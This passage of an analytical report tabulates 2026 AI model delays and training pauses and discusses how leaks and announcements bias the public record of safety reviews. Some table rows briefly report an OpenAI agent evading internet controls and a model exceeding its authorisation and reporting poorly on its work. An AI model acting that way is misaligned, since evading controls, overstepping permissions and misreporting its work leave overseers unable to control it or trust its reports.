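| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | No known change | OpenAI | Strongest safeguards yet | None; funding round under way |
| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | General release about four months later | Anthropic's executives, reportedly encouraged by the trustees | Cyber safeguards were not ready | None |
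| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Some training paused for two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities limited to a few testers | OpenAI | Critical cyber threshold | None |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Paused for less than eight weeks | OpenAI | An agent evaded internet controls | None; funding talks under way |
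| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release cancelled; successor came seven weeks later | OpenAI | Exceeded its authorisation and reported poorly on its work | None; funding talks under way |
| Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Pretraining delayed at least six weeks | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Better security and alignment | Prospectus warned investors of lost revenue |
| Newer Anthropic models, November 2026 | General release on hold, with no end date | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Safeguards must catch up | None |
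| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Delayed by an unknown amount | Meta; Zuckerberg announced it | Safety and security concerns | None |

No case meets all three conditions. There is good evidence that a developer skipped or shortened a review in the GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 cases, but it suggests that competition was the reason. There is evidence that investors' doubts were part of the background to the launch of Opus 5.5, but no evidence that the review changed.

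### Leaks and announcements

Companies announce delays themselves, but hurried reviews usually come to light because a former employee talks, a tester complains to a journalist or an outsider notices that a report is missing. The record therefore depends on who had a reason to speak, so comparing the number of delayed and hurried reviews can't show that developers became more cautious in 2026.

Suppose developers shortened 20 reviews and extended 20. If leaks revealed a fifth of the shortened reviews and companies announced four-fifths of the extended ones, the public would know of 4 shortened reviews and 16 extended ones. These numbers are invented, but a similar imbalance in disclosure could produce much of the pattern in 2026. Staff with valuable shares may also be less willing to leak just before they can sell them.

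Leaks have their own bias, because people who leave a company angry remember its worst weeks and journalists have little reason to write about a review that took the planned time. Companies also keep some delays quiet. The public knows that OpenAI's committee formally asked for two delays only because of the Musk trial.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes the strongest case against taking announced delays at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins, and the company itself decides when its security is good enough. The post accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the October filing better evidence than the November essay, which got far more attention.

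The post also says that Anthropic's warnings about AI often come close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such events were frequent. Between Amodei's essays of 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 54 fell within a week of at least one of these events, so an announcement on a random day would have had about a two-thirds chance of looking suspicious. Neither essay appeared within a week of one. The first came 10 days before Opus 5.5 and the second 11 days after the listing.

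The same arithmetic applies to launches near financial dates, so critics should be careful about what they infer from the timing. If a developer is raising money for much of the year, many of its launches will happen during a funding round, whatever the reason for their timing.

Developers could settle many of these arguments by publishing each safety review's planned and actual start and finish dates, along with any planned tests they dropped. Outside evaluators could check the dates. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data and staff, so such access is possible. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. To connect a change to a review with investors, an evaluator would also need to see the messages and board papers in which someone set the deadline.
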